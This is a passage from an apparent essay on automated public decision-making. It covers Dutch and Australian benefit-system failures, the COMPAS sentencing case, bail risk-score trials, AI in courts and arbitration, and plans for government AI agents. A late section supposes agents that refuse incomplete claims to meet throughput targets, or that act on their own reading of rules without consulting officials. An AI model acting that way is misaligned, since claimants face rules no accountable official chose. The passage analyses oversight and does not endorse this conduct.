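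The foundation completes about 300 cases a month but would need to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of making every eligible person an offer by the end of 2027. At the present rate, the work would last until about the middle of 2029. Enneking (2026) reported in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that in October 2026, six years after the operation began, the government was still proposing a law to clarify the operation's steps and deadlines.

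The repair also produced mistakes. NL Times, citing the newspaper NRC, reports that at least 20,000 of the people compensated were not victims. The government had treated parents as victims if the tax authority stopped their benefit without first sending a letter giving them a chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that many had received such a letter. But ministers and senior officials assumed the records of these letters were incomplete and didn't let staff use them, partly for fear of seeming to treat parents unfairly again. Government auditors have since confirmed that the records are accurate. The ministry says nobody can know how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

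If the figure of 20,000 is right, the mistake cost at least 600 million euros. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the mistake also delayed help for real victims and that the government will not ask for the money back. Reclaiming it would mean sending large demands to thousands of families for a second time.

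### Why repair falls behind

Even a small error rate can take a long time to correct. Suppose a hypothetical system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 3% of them, or 30, wrong. If the department discovers the fault after 400 days, it has 12,000 wrong decisions to correct. A team that corrects 25 a day will need 480 days.

- Wrong decisions = decisions per day × error rate × days until discovery
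- Days of repair = wrong decisions ÷ repairs per day

If the team works through the cases in order, the first person wronged waits 400 days for a correction and the last waits 480. This assumes the department stops the system as soon as it discovers the fault. If the system keeps running, it adds 30 errors a day while the team corrects 25, so the team never catches up.

A department can change each of these terms, apart from the error rate, without making the software any better.

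| Change | Wrong decisions | Days of repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 480 |
| The system decides only a tenth of cases at first | 1,200 | 48 |
| An audit finds the fault after 40 days | 1,200 | 48 |
| The team can correct 100 cases a day | 12,000 | 120 |
| All three | 120 | About 1 |

Introducing a system in stages works only if the early cases resemble the later ones. A department that starts with employees who have tidy payroll records will learn little about how the system handles self-employed cleaners.

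An early audit can be small. If staff properly investigate 20 randomly chosen decisions a day, they will have checked 800 after 40 days and should have found about 24 errors, enough to show that something is wrong. The same staff could do the repairs later, so the institution can keep spare capacity for repair without paying people to sit idle.

Delayed enforcement stops many wrong decisions from hurting anyone, though it doesn't reduce the number made. Suppose the department waits 30 days before it stops a payment or collects a debt, and the audit finds the fault on day 40. Only the wrong decisions from the first ten days, about 300, will have taken effect. The delay should apply only when the state takes something away, because someone waiting for her first payment needs it promptly.

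Repairs take longer in practice than in the model. Staff have to find people who have moved, and may have to reconstruct what happened years ago. Dutch officials also underestimated how many people would apply, so they planned a much smaller operation than they needed.

### Australia's job-seeker penalties

Most unemployed Australians who receive benefits must attend appointments and apply for jobs. Since 2018 a largely automated scheme, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has penalised those who repeatedly fail to do so. Someone who reaches the last stage can lose one week's payment, then two weeks' payment, and then have the payment cancelled. After a cancellation, they go without payment for at least four weeks and must reapply.

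In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law on these penalties. Until then, an official who found that a person had no reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the payment. Now the official also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate, for example if the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment automatically when an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse.

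The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces how long it took to stop the unlawful cancellations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which runs the scheme, didn't notice the mistake for 17 months, until outside lawyers advising on something else pointed it out in September 2023. The department had draft legal advice by March 2024 but didn't pause the cancellations until July. The Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, concluded that the department had passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it. The system had made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people.

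Even the pause was incomplete. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after July under a separate rule. The department didn't pause that rule until late September, and made no public announcement at the time. In February 2025 job seekers were still receiving letters warning of a cancellation that could no longer happen.

The 964 people affected were far fewer than in the Dutch scandal, but the department didn't start contacting them until June 2025, 11 months after the pause. By 1 December it had repaid 604 of them a total of about 873,000 Australian dollars, or roughly 1,445 each. It had decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had applied the law correctly. Some of the others had to find evidence about events three years earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) called this unfair,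 since the agencies had made the error. Of the people affected, 46% were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of those using the service.

The Dutch government paid too many people because it chose to believe their claims, while the Australian department's demand for proof risked leaving out people it owed. The size of the payment should affect which risk to take. If the average repayment had stayed the same, repaying all 964 Australians would have cost about 1.4 million dollars, half a million more than the department had paid. That seems a small amount to spend to spare them the search for old evidence. Paying someone a flat 30,000 euros by mistake costs much more. An agency could immediately return whatever it took unlawfully and investigate only claims for further losses.

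### What to show before a system returns

On 26 October 2026 the Australian government brought back two of the penalties. It can again cancel payments when people don't get back in touch with employment services within four weeks of being told to, and suspend payments when they refuse suitable work. DEWR expects the rest to return in early 2027.

The Ombudsman had recommended that cancellations under the 2022 law stay paused until the department had corrected the errors and could ensure that cancellations were lawful. That is a sensible minimum, but the scheme's history suggests it is hard to meet. The department already tested whether its software followed its internal rules. Those rules no longer matched the statute, so the software could pass every such test and still act unlawfully. Tests therefore have to check the software against the statute itself.

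The department also needs to show that its corrections haven't caused new faults. In 2023 it fixed two errors that had kept people in the penalty stage for too long, but the fixes caused a third error, which led to 99 incorrect penalties. The department would catch many such errors if it reran a large set of old cases after every change and compared the results with answers that officials had worked out by hand. In June 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte found the system so unstable that the firm could give no assurance about the system's decisions.

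Simon Duggan, the department's most senior official, promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that no penalty would resume until its processes and software could work as the law requires. The remaining penalties, including the cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful, will stay paused until arrangements are in place to involve people in key decisions. Returning the penalties in stages follows the repair model, and announcing the October date in early August gave job seekers time to prepare.

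Five organisations in the department's own reference group said that the department had not adequately shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions (Antipoverty Centre, 2026, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*). They reported that callers to the department's helpline routinely waited more than three hours for help with unfair penalties. The resumed cancellations matter to far more people than the 964, because the government made more than 80,000 cancellations of this type in the year before the pause. Economic Justice Australia, one of the five organisations, estimates that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman has not ruled on that estimate but has noted concerns about this type of cancellation.

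The helpline matters because a reinstated system will make some mistakes, however well it is tested. Safeguards should also be in place before the penalties resume. In 2022 Parliament required the department to set out protections for people subject to its automated processes, covering matters such as bias and natural justice, but four years later these were still in draft.

In Australia, the department that ran the scheme unlawfully also decides whether its own repairs have made the system ready. Pettit's theory would support an outside check, such as requiring the Ombudsman to confirm the test results before the department restores a penalty. The department could fairly reply that Parliament enacted these penalties and that officials shouldn't suspend a law indefinitely. But Parliament also enacted the protections, and the department restored the penalties before the protections.

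### When an agency can't do without its system

Australia could pause its penalties for two years because people kept their money. Software that pays benefits is much harder to withdraw. Suppose such a system decides 1,000 claims a day, and an official can decide ten. A department that withdraws the system with 20 officials on staff can decide only 200 claims a day. If hiring and training the other 80 it needs takes 120 working days, 96,000 people will be waiting for a decision by then.

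A minister who learns that the system gets 30 claims a day wrong may therefore keep it running, because switching it off would leave 800 a day undecided. She may be right to do so, but she and Parliament no longer have the choice that oversight of the system was supposed to give them.

Canada's government cut hundreds of pay advisers' jobs before it launched Phoenix, a payroll system for federal employees, in 2016. When Phoenix began underpaying people, overpaying them or not paying them at all, experienced staff had gone and the government had no adequate fallback. It had become dependent on ordinary software, with no AI involved. The country's auditor general later called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight.

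Restoring human judgement in Australia has also been slow and expensive. The government set aside 44 million dollars to fix the penalty system, and The Point (2026) reported that most of it would fund human decision-makers. That is about 50 times what the department had repaid to the people whose payments it had unlawfully cancelled.

An agency can lose its knowledge of how an automated system works even when its staff remain. When DEWR drafted the 2022 law, its policy team assumed the lawyers understood how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording would do. Services Australia, which made the decisions, asked about the change from "must" to "may" but accepted DEWR's assurance that nothing would need to change. Officials who can't say exactly what a system does will struggle to take over from it.

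They will also struggle without good records. The Ombudsman found that the outside companies that help job seekers often recorded little about a person's circumstances. Between July and September 2024, 61% of the findings that someone could not meet the requirements rested on newly disclosed information. An official who takes over from the software with only the old file might miss the illness or homelessness that should have prevented a penalty. In the Dutch case, good records existed but the people in charge didn't trust them.

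Storing data in a vendor's own format also makes a system harder to withdraw, because a replacement may not be able to read it. An institution can remain dependent on a vendor even after losing trust in its product. In 2019 the High Court in London found that bugs in Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu built for the British Post Office, had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. Prosecutors had used such shortfalls to convict hundreds of people who ran post offices. In 2025 the Post Office was still extending Fujitsu's contract because it had no replacement ready.

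An agency can test whether it could manage without an AI system by practising. Officials could decide a random 1% of claims from scratch, which would keep up their skills and provide a comparison for audits. Once a year, the agency could switch the system off for a day in one region. It could also check that another program can read its exported records and that these include the reasons for each decision. These measures reduce the savings from automation, but an agency underestimates the cost of automation if it counts savings that depend on giving up its alternatives.

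### Stability and the limits of reversal

If every decision can be reversed, nobody can rely on one. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller counted reasonable constancy over time among the things a legal system needs to guide people at all. A family that receives an award wants to sign a lease without worrying that the department will withdraw the award. Legal systems therefore set time limits on appeals and often protect people who relied in good faith on an official decision.

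The cases support the objection. Dutch parents suffered because the state could reopen a whole year's benefit after they had spent it. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS both searched through years of past payments. A department that can revise any award whenever its software finds a discrepancy has the sort of power that worries Pettit, even if it rarely uses it.

But in all these examples, the state reverses decisions in its own favour. The law can make it easier to reverse decisions in the claimant's favour. It can let a claimant reopen a wrong refusal years later, especially when the department's own fault misled her, while giving the department only a short time to reclaim an overpayment unless it proves fraud. This would cost public money, but the department can spread the loss across all taxpayers, while a claimant has to repay the whole sum herself. The Dutch decision not to reclaim compensation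 from thousands of parents fits this principle, although the government could have avoided much of the expense by checking its letters first.

The asymmetry works less well when one person's gain is another's loss. If software wrongly awards a public contract or the last place at a school, correcting the mistake takes something from a winner who did nothing wrong. Delaying enforcement helps because a department can correct the award before the winner hires workers or the child starts at the school. After that, it may be fairer to let the winner keep the contract or place and compensate the person who should have won.

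Withdrawing a system needn't unsettle the law either. People need to rely on the rule about who qualifies, and officials can apply the same rule when the software is off. An unannounced change to the rule is a greater threat to stability, and a vendor's update to a language model might cause one. A family that qualified in March could then be refused in April on identical facts. A department that kept the old version could at least rerun the claim to find out why.

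## Courts: whether judging can be delegated to AI

Judges have often played a part when governments gave up faulty systems. A Dutch court ended SyRI, and the Australian government conceded that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful only after a claimant took it to the Federal Court. Courts can also fail people, as the Dutch Council of State did when it accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule for years. But someone who can't get a department to listen usually has nowhere to go but the courts, so automating a court is riskier than automating a benefits office.

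### The check on everyone else

Courts settle disputes and also decide whether other public bodies have acted within the law. An automated appeal is a weak check on an automated decision, and a court would be a weak check on a government department if both relied on similar software.

Suppose a department's model wrongly refuses payments to 100 people, and all of them appeal. If tribunal members look at the evidence afresh and miss one error in ten, ten people will be left without their money. A tribunal that used the same model, or another trained on the same past decisions, might uphold nearly all 100 refusals. The tribunal's model could be more accurate on average than its human members and still be a worse check, because an appeal has to catch the cases the first model got wrong.

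The government is a party to many court cases. If a ministry chooses, pays for and updates the courts' software, one side in those cases has some influence over the judge's tools.

Courts can still use software to schedule hearings or transcribe evidence, because these tasks leave the judging to the judge. The difficulty begins when software advises on the outcome of a case.

### Loomis and the secret score

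The best-known ruling on such advice is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a report on him with a COMPAS assessment attached.

COMPAS, made by a company then called Northpointe, uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score their risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of reoffending violently, each from one to ten. The scores come from comparing the person with similar people, so COMPAS can identify a high-risk group but not which of its members will offend. Loomis scored high on all three.

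The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. The sentences totaled 11 years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis could see his scores and the answers to 21 questions about his record, including that he had been arrested 12 times. He couldn't see how COMPAS weighed those answers, because Northpointe treated that as a trade secret. The two sides couldn't even agree on how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis argued that it counted his sex as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men.

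All seven justices upheld the sentence. They reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and argue that other facts made the scores inaccurate, and that he and the trial judge had seen the same assessment. The score was also only one of several factors, and the trial judge had said afterwards that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

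The Wisconsin court ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports must also warn judges that the method is secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) points out that the tool's developer had said the last of these himself.

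The argument that Loomis could check the answers is weak, because he couldn't check how COMPAS weighted them. It also doesn't help much that the trial judge knew as little as Loomis did. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

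The argument that the score made no difference weakens the case for buying such scores, because a score that never changes a sentence is harmless but useless. If a score does change a sentence, someone spends more or less time in prison because of a calculation that no one in the courtroom can examine. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to find a middle way by saying that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. To follow that rule, judges must know how much a score influenced them, which is hard because people readily defer to a system's advice. A judge who already leans towards prison and then sees three high scores may sincerely believe that the scores changed nothing.

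The warnings have a similar problem, since a judge who learns that a score may be biased still doesn't know how far to discount it. Abrahamson would have required judges to explain on the record how relevant and reliable they found the tool. She also cited a study in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that is right, Wisconsin could have used a simple, published formula instead and lost very little accuracy.

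Secrecy matters more because so many courts use the same product. Lazar observes that influencing bail decisions across many American jurisdictions once required going through their legislatures and courts. Northpointe's chief executive could do so by telling the company's engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another.

### How scores change judges' decisions

The case for giving judges such scores owes much to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a model on several years of New York City bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. It could have cut missed court appearances by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42% without more missed appearances. But the model replaced the judges in the simulation, so the study couldn't show what judges would do with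 a score in front of them.

It is hard to tell whether judges decide well, because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the data come from the same decision system that researchers hope to improve.

A randomised trial can partly solve this problem without anyone having to guess what a particular defendant would have done if released. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without a score and release 700 people, of whom 140 commit a new offence. In another 1,000 cases they see the score and release 750, of whom 150 offend. Because cases were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. With the score, judges released ten more of these people, so they must have detained about ten fewer. They detained 50 fewer people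 in all, so the other 40 or so would not have offended. The score therefore led to about ten more mistaken releases and 40 fewer mistaken detentions.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This score uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A local formula turns the predictions into a recommendation for or against cash bail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial of the same assessment in four Utah counties.

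| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Recommendation was release without cash bail | 64% | 65% |
| Judges released without cash bail, no score shown | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Judges released without cash bail, score shown | 74.4% | 23.6% |

The recommendations favoured release about equally often in both places, although the defendants and the local formulas differed. Dane County's judges were more lenient than the recommendations, and seeing them left the overall release rate almost unchanged. Utah's judges were much harsher, and seeing the score made them about five percentage points more likely to order release. Even then, they demanded cash in about 72% of the cases where the recommendation was against it. They decided from paper files, without a hearing, so extra information may have been more useful to them.

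In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the risk score did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Following its recommendations automatically would have been worse than letting the judges decide alone, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who didn't need it, especially non-white defendants. A language model also did worse than the judges, but that comparison dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models. The figures also come from interim data. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020), found hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

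Whether the change in Utah was an improvement depends on how harmful one thinks unnecessary bail is. Imai and colleagues tried many weights for the harm of bail and the harm of crime. Decisions made with the score tended to look better as they attached more harm to bail. No trial can determine those weights, so somebody with public authority has to choose them.

They also identify a flaw in risk scores themselves. A score predicts what will happen if the judge releases someone without bail, but the judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Two defendants might each have a 30% risk of rearrest if released without bail. Bail might reduce the risk to 10% for the first and leave it at 30% for the second, or even raise it if he can't pay and loses his job while in jail. There is a case for bail only for the first defendant, but their risk scores are identical.

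Judges also differ from one another. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm, and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. This needn't conflict with the Dane County result, since the courts and algorithms were different. But it means that judges are not uniformly better or worse than the algorithm, so a court that wanted to know when to trust an override would have to track how each judge's overrides turned out.

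### What China, Colombia and the European Union allow

Chinese courts use AI widely. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen introduced a language model that assists judges at many stages of a case, from filing to drafting the judgment. But the Supreme People's Court had ruled in December 2022 that AI may never decide a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output is for reference only, and the judge remains responsible.

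Officially, the software only advises. Some Chinese courts have also used programs that warn when a draft judgment departs from the outcomes of similar cases. Such a warning can expose a careless or corrupt decision, but if the judge's superiors can see it, the judge has a reason to conform even when the case is unusual. Because China's courts answer to the Communist Party, a tool that makes judges more consistent can also make them easier for the Party to control.

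In ruling T-323 of August 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's use of ChatGPT. The mother of an autistic boy had asked for his health insurer to waive fees and cover transport to his therapy. The judge who heard the appeal in Cartagena ruled for the boy and included in the judgment questions he had asked ChatGPT and its answers. One question was whether autistic children are exempt from fees for their therapy.

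The Constitutional Court found no breach of the right to a fair process, because the judge had worked out his decision and reasons before he used the chatbot. It said that AI must not replace a judge's own reasoning, and that judges who use it must disclose this, check the results and protect personal data. It also ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines, which appeared that December.

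Disclosure let the boy's insurer read and dispute what the machine had contributed, which Loomis could not do. The two rulings are otherwise similar. Both courts accepted the tool because they were satisfied that it hadn't determined the result, and both relied heavily on the judge's own account of its role. This test will get harder to apply as judges begin to use a model before making up their minds, which is when it would save them the most work.

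The EU's AI Act instead regulates AI as a product. It classes as high-risk any AI system meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight. Software for purely administrative tasks is exempt. An explanatory passage in the act says that final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity", but the binding articles do not ban automated judgments outright. The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

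### Arbitration between parties who can refuse

The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that runs private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025, starting with construction disputes that the parties want decided on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims, lets the parties check the summaries, and then drafts an award with reasons. Although it is called an arbitrator, it only proposes an outcome, because a human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award.

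Both sides must agree to use the AI arbitrator, and this agreement meets most of the conditions that a benefit claimant's "consent" fails. A builder and a property owner know what they are choosing, and either can refuse and have a human arbitrator from the start. Refusing means spending some extra time and money, but they keep their right to a decision. The award binds only the two of them and sets no precedent.

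Consent to AI arbitration means more when the parties give it after a dispute has arisen. Two companies that choose the system at that point know what is at stake, while a customer who accepts a phone company's standard terms, with an AI arbitrator on page 30, has agreed to very little. Even the builder's choice relies on a public court, which can set aside an award if, for example, the arbitrator was biased or went beyond what the parties had asked for. Private parties can safely experiment with AI judgment partly because a human court still supervises the result.

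### A judge who could stand in the dock

A criminal defendant can't decline the court's authority, so any claim she has to a human judge must rest on something other than consent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) base it on "role-reversibility", which means that the person who judges could have been the one facing judgment. A juror who convicts someone of theft knows that she could one day be on trial herself. This gives judging a sense of "there but for the grace of god" and lets everyone see the verdict as a community governing itself. Because no machine can be arrested or imprisoned, they suggest that the law won't be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

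In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible. They hold that a humane legal system needs mercy and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. A program could shorten sentences in the kinds of cases where judges have been merciful. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably say that this is only another rule, but a prisoner released early might not care whether the reason was a rule or mercy. Human mercy can also be unequal, because judges can more easily imagine themselves in the place of defendants who resemble them.

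In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters for the ends it serves, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end is restraint, since people who must live under their own rulings have a reason not to be too harsh. A machine has no privileges to protect, so it may not need that reason, although the people who design it might.

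Sparks and Jayaram generally welcome automation because they think it reduces domination, but they accept that being sentenced by a machine would make most people uneasy. They doubt that role-reversibility explains this unease. They imagine a society that picks some children at random to rule for life, with wide discretion over how to apply the law. Everyone there could have been either a ruler or a subject, yet the rulers' decisions would hardly look like a community governing itself.

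Sparks and Jayaram suggest that a different reversal matters, in which the defendant evaluates the judge in return. She can point out mistakes, but she can also blame the judge for being careless or cruel and expect the judge to feel it. They think this shared vulnerability makes the judge's power easier to reconcile with equality. In a caste system, the lower castes may not reproach the upper ones. A machine can be wrong, but it makes no sense to resent it. The defendant could blame the designer, but the designer is far from the courtroom and can often say, sometimes truthfully, that nobody could have foreseen the case. Sparks and Jayaram offer the idea tentatively and allow that being able to criticise a system may be enough.

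Real judges with life tenure, such as those in the US federal courts, are a harder case than the imaginary rulers. They are subject to the criminal law, so the roles could in principle be reversed, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat reversibility as a matter of degree. But a judge who has sentenced drug dealers for 30 years has little reason to expect to be in their position. The defendant can blame her, but the law deliberately protects judges from many of the consequences of blame by making it very hard to sue them for their rulings or remove them from office. This protection lets a judge acquit somebody the public hates. If blame is supposed to influence decisions, the public's blame will usually be louder than the defendant's. So a judge should have to hear the blame and answer it with reasons, without having to give way to it.

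Juries fit the original argument best, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson intend. Jurors come from the community and go back to it, and any of them could face a jury later. But juries fit the argument from blame badly, because they deliberate in private and usually give no reasons. A convicted man may resent all 12 jurors without ever knowing who misjudged him or why. Anyone who thinks jury verdicts are legitimate must therefore either give up the demand for someone to blame or accept that being able to blame someone else in the courtroom, such as the judge or the prosecutor, is enough. The second answer would also allow a machine to do the jury's work under a human judge, which Sparks and Jayaram probably would not want to concede.

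Both arguments are hardest to defend if a machine is more accurate than people. Suppose human courts wrongly convict 20 of every 1,000 defendants and a machine would wrongly convict five. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that there is a reason to keep human judgment even if machines become better by every measure of results. But keeping it would mean convicting 15 more innocent people so that everyone could have a human judge, and it is hard to see how one could justify that to them.

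One reply is that nobody could establish those figures. Researchers can observe whether a released defendant returns to court, but they have no similar way to learn who was really guilty in 1,000 contested trials. They may also have no agreed standard for how long a sentence someone deserves.

Even if the figures were right, a court wouldn't have to choose between the jury and the machine. It could convict only when both found the defendant guilty. If neither verdict influenced the other, at most five innocent people in 1,000 would go to prison, and fewer if the two tended to be wrong about different people. Everyone convicted would still have faced jurors who could have stood in her place. But more guilty people would go free, and a victim might have only a machine to blame for the acquittal. To avoid that, the court could have a second human panel rehear the case and decide the verdict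 whenever the jury voted to convict and the machine did not.

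## AI agents in government: who controls them and who can check them

A court that used a machine alongside a jury could still have people hear every case. Keeping people involved in every case is harder with AI agents, because an agent can decide a claim and send the payment before any official opens the file. Some governments want agents to do a large share of their work. Whether anyone could control the agents depends on what officials can check and on the companies that supply the models.

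### From advice to action

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its government announced that within two years it would move half of its federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will assess ministers and heads of agencies partly on how quickly they make the change, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

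The announcement doesn't explain how to count half of a government's operations. An agent that books appointments and an agent that refuses residence permits might each count as one service, though the second has far more power over people. The deadline could also distort the choice of what to automate. A minister assessed on speed has a reason to start with whatever is easiest and to see slow human checks as an obstacle.

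Most of what followed was preparation. In May the project team was still identifying what the shift would require, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop to launch the project's strategic work, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In September the government launched a system that only advises ministers (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026).

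On 25 November the UAE Cabinet approved Mira, a "concierge agent" that will help people use federal services from March 2027 (Gulf News, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026). The headline of Sky News Arabia's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد "ميره" المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026) describes Mira as the unified and exclusive platform for those services. If people have no other way to get these services, using Mira will not amount to consenting to it.

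In December the UAE Cabinet issued a decree-law that lets federal bodies use AI in their decisions without amending the separate laws that govern each body. Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, lists the law's safeguards. The public body remains responsible for the decision. It must tell people if AI played a substantive part in a decision with legal consequences for them, and they keep their existing rights to object and seek review. AI systems may analyse cases and recommend outcomes, but they may not exercise discretionary powers.

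The law also requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) describes a stricter requirement that humans review AI-generated decisions. These could be very different in practice, since "proportionate" oversight might mean an official checks one decision in 100.

The decree-law gives agents a legal basis, but not the democratic authorisation that Lazar requires. The UAE's Federal National Council only advises, and the rulers of the seven emirates appoint half its members. The Cabinet that wants the agents will also write the detailed regulations for them.

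Systems already in use are more modest. Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents*, give the example of Ukraine's Diia.AI, which carries out government services through a chat. Its first service was issuing income certificates, which takes little judgement once the system has the tax data. Abu Dhabi is building a similar system for dealing with several agencies at once. Parazzoli and Monge call these "citizen agents" because they act as go-betweens for citizens and the state. Filling in a form for someone requires much less authority than deciding whether to accept it, and a government that announces "AI agents" may mean either.

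Estonia's plan, which Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved in June 2026, is mainly about agents that act for people and companies. People often have to give an AI assistant complete access to their accounts and files. An "AI ID code" would instead give the assistant limited powers that its user can control, according to The News International's *How Estonia plans to control AI agents through digital identities* (2026). Bloomberg's headline said Estonia would grant bots legal rights. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, replies that the plan creates no new rights or legal personhood, and only lets Estonians authorise agents through the system they already use to authorise others to act for them. No agent had a code when the plan became public, and a government spokesman said much work remained, according to ABC Color's *Estonia planea crear identificaciones digitales para agentes de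 inteligencia artificial* (2026).

The same idea could help with agents that act for the state. Lazar's litter constables had no authority because nobody could tell them from impostors. If a demand for £4,000 carried a code that identified the agent, the department behind it and the power it was using, the claimant could check whether the agent was entitled to send it. Aldane (2026) reports in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* that the government's purpose is to track the decisions that AI systems make. Such a record would show who acted, but not whether the decision was right.

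The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, published two accounts of AI agents in September 2026. One of them, *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026), explains that a person sets an agent's goal and boundaries but no longer directs each step. The working group, whose members come from several governments, thinks agents' abilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

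The other account, OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), draws on interviews with people who build or use agents. None of the 25 organisations interviewed reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy, according to *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. They commonly required a person's approval for steps that are hard to undo, such as making a payment or deleting data. The researchers had approached 74 organisations, and nine of the 25 that agreed were Japanese, so the sample is a poor guide to governments generally. Cautious organisations may also have been more willing to talk. Still, the practices they reported are much more restrained than the autonomous decision-making in the UAE's announcement.

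### Discretion moves to the agent

Sparks and Jayaram defended automation as a way to end officials' discretion. AI agents bring much of that discretion back, because an agent without a fixed rule has to interpret a phrase like "normally lives" for itself.

An agent also has discretion over procedure. Suppose the aunt's form says that her nephew sleeps at her flat four nights a week. One agent checks the school's records, finds the mother's address and refuses the claim. Another also asks the school who collects the boy, and learns that his aunt does every day. The agents may interpret "normally" the same way and still reach different results because one stopped looking sooner. The refusal letter would describe the school's records accurately, but neither the aunt nor a tribunal would learn from it that the agent hadn't asked who collects the boy.

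The goals that officials set can influence these choices. If a department tells an agent to clear 10,000 claims in a month, the agent may refuse incomplete claims because that is faster than asking for the missing papers. Claimants would then face a stricter rule that no official chose. Officials therefore have to publish an agent's goals and limits as well as the rules about who qualifies.

A legal ban on automated discretion may not prevent this. In German law, a vague phrase usually has one correct reading, so an agent that interprets "normally lives" thousands of times may never exercise discretion in the legal sense. The UAE's ban allows AI to make recommendations, and if officials accept all of them, the AI exercises the discretion in practice.

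A department could require the agent to stop and ask an official whenever the published rules don't settle a case, and then publish the official's answer as a rule for similar cases. An official accountable to the public would then make the choices the rules leave open, as Pettit's conditions require. But an agent that is confident in its own reading of the rules won't stop, even when they don't settle the case. The department can look for such cases by giving the same files to several models, or to one model with differently worded instructions. If the results differ, the rule probably needs a human decision.

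### When reviewers can't judge the work

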